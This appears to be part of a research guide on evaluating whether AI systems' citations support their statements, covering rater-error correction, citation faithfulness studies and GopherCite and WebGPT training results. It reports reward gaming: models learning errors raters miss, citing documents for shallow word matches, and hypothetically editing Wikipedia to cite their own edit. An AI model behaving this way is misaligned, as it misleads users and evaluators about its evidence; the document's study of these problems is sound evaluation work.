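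An expert should read each new pair before the evaluator uses it, because the replacement may support the statement by accident. The evaluator also needs some pairs that experts have confirmed are good, to measure how often raters reject a valid citation. These should use different statements from the new pairs, so that no rater sees the same statement twice.

The two rates make it possible to correct the results for the real items. Let *u* be the true share of real items that are unsupported, *c* the catch rate, *w* the share of good items that raters wrongly reject, and *r* the share of real items that they reject. Raters reject some unsupported items correctly and some supported ones by mistake:

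r = c × u + w × (1 − u)

Solving for *u* gives:

u = (r − w) / (c − w)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose raters catch 60% of the mismatches, wrongly reject 5% of the good citations and reject 15% of the real items. The estimated mismatch rate among the real items is then (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 18%.

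In a batch of 1,000 real items, that means about 182 are unsupported. Raters catch 109 of them, miss 73 and wrongly reject 41 supported items, which makes 150 rejections. The corrected figure is only three points above the raw one because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. With these error rates, they cancel completely when 11% of the items are unsupported. The raw figure is too high when the true share is below 11% and too low when it is above.

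These error rates are invented but plausible. By the earlier estimates, people who could read the whole article about endangered animals caught somewhat more of the wrong answers and accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones than these rates imply.

The precision of the corrected estimate depends on the sample sizes. With 400 real items, 100 mismatches and 100 good pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the 18% estimate runs from about 9% to 28%. The wrong-rejection rate adds as much to that uncertainty as the sample of real items does, and the catch rate adds less, so it would be a mistake to plant many mismatches and only a few good pairs. If raters reject good pairs as often as they reject real items, the estimate is zero, and all the rejections of real items could be false alarms.

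If raters make errors at the same rates on two systems, the correction widens the gap between the systems' scores but can't change which one is ahead. For example, rejection rates of 15% and 20% might become estimates of 18% and 27%. If raters find one system's errors harder to spot, each system needs its own mismatches.

The evaluator also has to measure the error rates under the same voting rule as the real labels, because majority voting discards a minority's rejections, both mistaken and correct. If three raters each catch 60% of mismatches and err independently, their majority catches 65% and wrongly rejects less than 1% of good pairs. But if each rater catches only 40% of some kind of error, the majority catches 35%.

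### Make the mismatches hard enough

Swapped sources are usually easier to catch than the mistakes AI systems make. If a page about Harrison is replaced with one about tax law, any rater who glances at it will reject it. A real error is more likely to involve a page on the right subject that lacks one detail. Raters then catch a smaller share of the real errors than of the planted ones, and the true unsupported share may be higher than the formula's estimate. The next table uses the same numbers as the example except for the catch rate for real errors.

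| Real errors that raters catch | Estimated unsupported share |
|---|---|
| 80% | 13% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 30% | 40% |

An evaluator who measured a 60% catch rate on easy swaps would report 18%, but if raters catch only 40% of the real errors, the correct figure is 29%.

It helps to plant mismatches of different difficulty and report the catch rate for each kind. An unrelated page tests whether raters look at the source at all, which many people in the trust experiments didn't. A page on the same subject that lacks the needed fact tests whether they look for that fact. The hardest kind is a passage that differs from the original in one respect, such as a date, a number or a condition. Li and colleagues describe legal citations with this kind of error, in which the source is real but the report omits a limiting condition or claims more than the source supports.

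The evaluator can then weight the catch rates by how common each kind of error is. If raters catch 90% of the unrelated pages and 40% of the subtle errors, and three quarters of the system's real errors are subtle, the combined catch rate is 52.5% and the estimate rises to 21%. It is hard to find out how common the subtle errors are. The items that raters rejected are a poor guide because they overrepresent the easy errors.

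The expert sample that measures agreement can also provide a more direct check for missed errors, if it is random and includes items that raters accepted. In the example, about 73 of the 850 accepted items are unsupported, so an expert who checked 100 accepted items should find about eight or nine errors. This check doesn't depend on how realistic the planted errors are, and it shows which kinds of error raters miss. But experts are expensive and make mistakes too, and eight or nine errors are too few for a precise estimate. A project that can afford both methods could use the expert sample to decide which errors to plant, then use the planted errors to track the raters from one batch to the next.

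## Decide what a supported label can be used for

An evaluator can correct a score for the errors that raters miss, but even perfect labels only show whether statements match their sources. That usually isn't enough information to choose a system, train a model or vouch for a fact.

### What a correct label leaves open

A supported statement can still be false, because the source may be wrong. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, trained to search the web and quote pages in support of its answers. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, the model answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The paper includes this example to show that the model sometimes quotes unreliable sources. If the quoted page makes the same claim, "supported" is the correct label for that answer.

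Limiting a system to trusted sites would prevent some of these answers. Menick and colleagues don't think it would be enough, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list of sites would cover every claim of interest.

An accurate source can still misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study whose results several other studies failed to replicate. A rater who sees only the cited study should label the answer "supported". Someone has to look for contrary evidence to discover the problem.

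Menick and colleagues suggest having a second AI system look for quotations against the claim. Extracts supporting each side helped crowdworkers in the single-turn debate experiment, but picking extracts from one short story is much easier than finding failed replications in the scientific literature.

A supported statement may also fail to answer the question. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asked in what era the British invasion in music happened, and the system listed the bands at its forefront. The source named the same bands, so the raters accepted the answer as supported. They needed several worked examples to learn to accept such answers, because people tend to judge an answer's quality as a whole.

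GopherCite, the DeepMind model that quotes its evidence, was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside. It replied that this was because they are the only fruit that does. Raters marked the answer as supported but not as a plausible reply. This case is less clear because the quoted page doesn't give that as the reason, so a stricter rater could also have marked the answer as unsupported.

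### Whether the system used the source it cites

A citation can be correct even if the system got the claim from somewhere else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the claim. A *faithful* citation must also point to a document that the system retrieved and that causally affected the claim.

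Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves a page that says it is Berlin. The model may take the answer from the page, or it may produce an answer it learned in training and cite the page because it matches, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. The answer and citation look the same either way, so even a very careful rater can't tell which happened.

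To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. They used 1,444 real user questions and followed four steps:

1. They gave the model a question and five Wikipedia passages, and it wrote an answer with citations.
2. They took a cited phrase from the answer and added it to a document that didn't support it. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
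3. They asked the question again with the doctored document among the sources.
4. If the new answer contained the same phrase, they checked whether the model cited the doctored document for it.

| Document they doctored | Answers that repeated the phrase | Answers that cited the doctored document |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
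| Document the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues altered documents to induce a model to cite them, and the model did so 57% of the time. Their abstract reports this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment didn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The doctored citations were also incorrect, since a bare name at the end of a passage doesn't support a claim about a film role. The experiment therefore shows that the model sometimes cites a document because it contains the right words. The model plausibly does the same when the document does support the claim, but the experiment doesn't measure how often. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited the two passages from its first answer, so it could have based its new answer on those and added the Nixon passage as an extra.

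A name added to a page on the right subject might look like real evidence. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited a doctored document and gave the model only that document. It produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when given a document it had cited in its first answer. They reasonably conclude that most of the doctored documents didn't contain the claim, but the check is noisy because the model often failed to repeat its own answer even with a document it had cited for it.

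Newer work suggests that the problem is real but less common in ordinary use. Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats this kind of test with an added control and estimates that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines a model's internal workings as it answers factual questions and reports that citation decisions depend heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the document refer to the same person or thing. This is consistent with the result from the doctored documents.

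Readers who only want to confirm that Berlin is Germany's capital can use a citation even if it is unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't rely on the cited document for its answer. Faithfulness matters more when people depend on a system to follow its documents. A shop's AI assistant, for instance, should quote this month's price list even if the model learned an older one in training. As long as the two lists agree, its citations will be correct and raters will give it perfect scores, whichever list it uses.

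An evaluator can test for this by changing a price in the list and asking again. If the assistant gives the old price and still cites the altered list, it isn't following the list. Wallat and colleagues proposed a similar condition but didn't test it. A model might respond to the change by using another document or its own memory, and they saw no reliable way to observe that from outside the model.

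### Why AIS leaves truth out

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude judgments about whether a statement is true from AIS, and they leave source quality to a separate measure. Developers can still choose trustworthy sources for their systems.

Raters should agree more easily on support than on truth, which is one argument for this narrow approach. Nakano and colleagues point out that claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and that it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for comparing a claim with a set of sources than for judging whether it is true.

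Separate verdicts also make faults easier to fix than a single score for truth, which would mix search problems with writing problems. If statements match poor sources, developers should improve the search. If the sources are good but the statements don't match them, the problem lies in how the model writes its answers.

The main objection is that people who see the label "supported" will take it to mean "true". Nakano and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own model, WebGPT. It made false statements less often than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because they cited sources. Since people tend to trust automated advice too much, they might rely on WebGPT more than its accuracy justified.

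The trust experiments found that links raised trust only slightly. But they didn't vary the labels, so they don't show how readers would understand "supported". In everyday English, a supported claim is one we have some reason to believe. Even GopherCite's instructions told raters that the evidence had to convince them the whole answer was true.

The objection is a good reason to change what users see, but not to stop asking raters a narrow question. Raters can keep the label "supported", while users see "The cited page says this" with the page's publisher and date.

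Source quality is still hard to judge, even when it's judged separately from support. Nakano and colleagues had to make difficult decisions about which sources their raters should trust, and they don't expect everyone to agree with them. Keeping those decisions separate from the support labels at least lets other people see them and apply their own standards to the same labels.

### What a high support score rewards

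Rashkin and colleagues compared three summarisation systems on 200 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. MatchSum copies sentences from the article, BigBird writes its own, and Pointer-Gen does both. Raters also judged the reference summaries, which come from journalists' highlights of the articles. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Summaries | Interpretable | Supported, of interpretable | Unsupported summaries |
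|---|---|---|---|
| MatchSum (copies) | 90.0% | 99.4% | 1 of 180 |
| Pointer-Gen (mixes) | 90.0% | 97.8% | 4 of 180 |
| BigBird (rewrites) | 90.0% | 87.2% | 23 of 180 |
| Human-written references | 86.0% | 54.1% | 79 of 172 |

The score favours systems that copy whole sentences, because copying can hardly add anything the article doesn't say, while every new phrase risks a mistake. It doesn't measure the benefits of rewriting, such as combining facts from several paragraphs or leaving out clutter. A system that always copied an article's first three sentences would probably score close to 100%, even if the main news came later.

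Raters judged only whether the article contained the information in a summary, not whether the information was true, so the last row doesn't show that journalists get nearly half of their summaries wrong. For example, one reference summary says that Blackpool, an English football club, are bottom of the Championship, the country's second division. The article, which is about a defender the club hopes to sign, says that Blackpool expect to play in a lower division next season but doesn't give their league position.

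Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the journalist assumed sports readers already knew the standings. They also noticed that some highlights referred to a picture or headline that had probably appeared with the article. The raters didn't have that material. Because they judged each summary as a whole, one extra fact was enough to make it fail.

Some of the 79 unsupported summaries may contain real mistakes. To find them, someone would have to check the extra facts against other sources.

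The low score is still useful to a developer who wants to train a summariser on these highlights. A journalist who adds the league position probably knows it, but a model that learns to add similar details may have to make them up.

### What happens when the labels train a model

GopherCite is an early example of a model trained on support labels. Menick and colleagues first used the labels to filter training data. An existing model, Gopher, wrote tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. About 5,000 answers that were both plausible and supported became training examples.

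The GopherCite researchers then trained a *reward model*, which predicts how people will rate an answer. They trained it on 33,242 pairs of answers to predict which answer in a pair raters would prefer and whether they would mark an answer as both plausible and supported. GopherCite could write up to 64 answers and submit the one with the highest predicted rating. The researchers also used the predictions for *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model so that it produces more answers with high ratings.

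This raised the share of answers that raters judged plausible and supported. On short factual questions, the share rose from 50.4% for a single answer to 80.0% for the best of 64. On questions that asked for an explanation, it rose from 36.4% to 66.9% with reinforcement learning and a choice of 16 answers.

On the explanation questions, when the model trained with reinforcement learning had more answers to choose from, the combined score rose but raters found a smaller share of the chosen answers plausible. The reward model seems to have found answers with better evidence partly by passing over more sensible replies.

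GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers, show that supported answers can still be false. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but in a separate evaluation of the same answers, raters found only 22.4% truthful. So at least 36.9% of all the answers were plausible and supported but false, which is more than 60% of those that passed the support test. The share would be much lower on ordinary questions.

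For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues think clearer instructions could reduce these errors, because the raters' training hadn't covered fiction or metaphor.

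Requiring a quote makes some true answers hard to support, even with better instructions. If no page says that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, a model that gives the correct answer has nothing to quote. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because articles debunk the myth that we use only 10%. Training a model to give supported answers can therefore push it towards claims that someone has written down, including jokes and fiction.

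Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT's reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They didn't use separate support labels, but they told raters to look for trustworthy references. WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA questions were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. Nakano and colleagues partly attribute these results to reliable sources. But WebGPT and GopherCite started from different models and wrote different kinds of answers, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from the sources.

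With their method, as with support labels, a model gets a high rating by choosing references that raters find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represent the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw an early sign of this problem in WebGPT, which usually answered as if a question's assumptions were true. They expect the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. In principle, a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit, but WebGPT could only search and follow existing links.

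Training can also teach a model to make the errors that raters miss. Suppose raters reject 90% of unrelated sources, 40% of subtle mismatches and 5% of good citations, as in the invented examples used to correct the scores. If every accepted answer earns a reward, the model is rewarded for 10% of unrelated sources, 60% of subtle mismatches and 95% of good citations. Good citations are still rewarded most often, but when the model can't find one, a subtle mismatch is six times as likely to earn a reward as an unrelated source.

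No study described here has measured this for support labels. The closest evidence is the experiment in which a reward based on Chatbot Arena made a model's answers more convincing but no more accurate.

### Recent alternatives to rewarding support

Some researchers train models by rewarding results that a computer can check. Khan and Bhuyan compared a model with three search agents that had been trained from it with rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations were unfaithful about as often as the original model's, and one agent was slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that developers have to train and measure faithfulness separately from correctness.

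*ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a more direct reward for citing. A small model reads a passage from a published paper with a citation missing, searches for the cited paper and selects one. It earns 1 if it picks the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. Scoring is easy and needs no raters. But the model earns 0 for picking a different paper that supports the passage equally well, and it still earns 1 for matching the author when the author chose poorly. The task also trains the model to find a source for an existing sentence, not to write sentences that its sources support.

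Rewarding the amount of evidence would be riskier. When Li and colleagues gave a legal research system a tool for searching court cases as well as laws, its score for supplying evidence rose from 0.34 to 0.49, but its score for citation reliability fell from 0.80 to 0.74. The combined score still rose, from 0.97 to 1.03 out of 2, so a developer who looked only at the combined score would have missed the decline in reliability.

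In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave a system feedback on its citations and had it revise its reports. Feedback on whether each source existed, was accurately described and supported the claim improved the reports more clearly than only filtering out sources that didn't exist. The experiment didn't train the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same checks were used as a reward.

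These studies test different rewards and tools, and none of them trains a model on human support labels and then measures the side effects. GopherCite's 2022 results are still the most direct evidence here on those side effects.

### Match the check to the use

Comparing systems is the safest use of support labels, because evaluators can look at other scores before choosing a system. If they use only the support score, they will tend to choose systems that copy from their sources.

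Filtering training data with these labels removes some unsupported statements but leaves others in. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, about 73 of the 850 that raters accepted were unsupported, and the raters also rejected 41 supported ones. A developer should look at what the filter removes, because it may remove all the statements that combine several sources and leave mostly copied sentences.

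Labels used to reward a model need closer monitoring, because the model changes in response to them. GopherCite's reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the document, so it couldn't detect a quotation taken out of context. Raters who check the trained model should see the text around each quotation. Seeded mismatches should also include the kinds of error the model has started to make, since the catch rate measured before training may no longer apply.

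A supported label isn't enough to establish that a statement is true. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the source is reliable and whether other good sources disagree.

| Use | What support labels can show | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | Which system's statements match their sources more often | Whether the answers address the question and include the main facts |
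| Filtering training data | Which examples raters accept as supported | Expert review of random samples of both accepted and rejected examples |
| Rewarding a model | Whether raters accept that an answer matches its quoted source | New labels after training, with the surrounding text visible, and a separate test of truth |
| Certifying facts | That a particular source makes the claim | A subject expert's assessment of the source and a search for contrary evidence |
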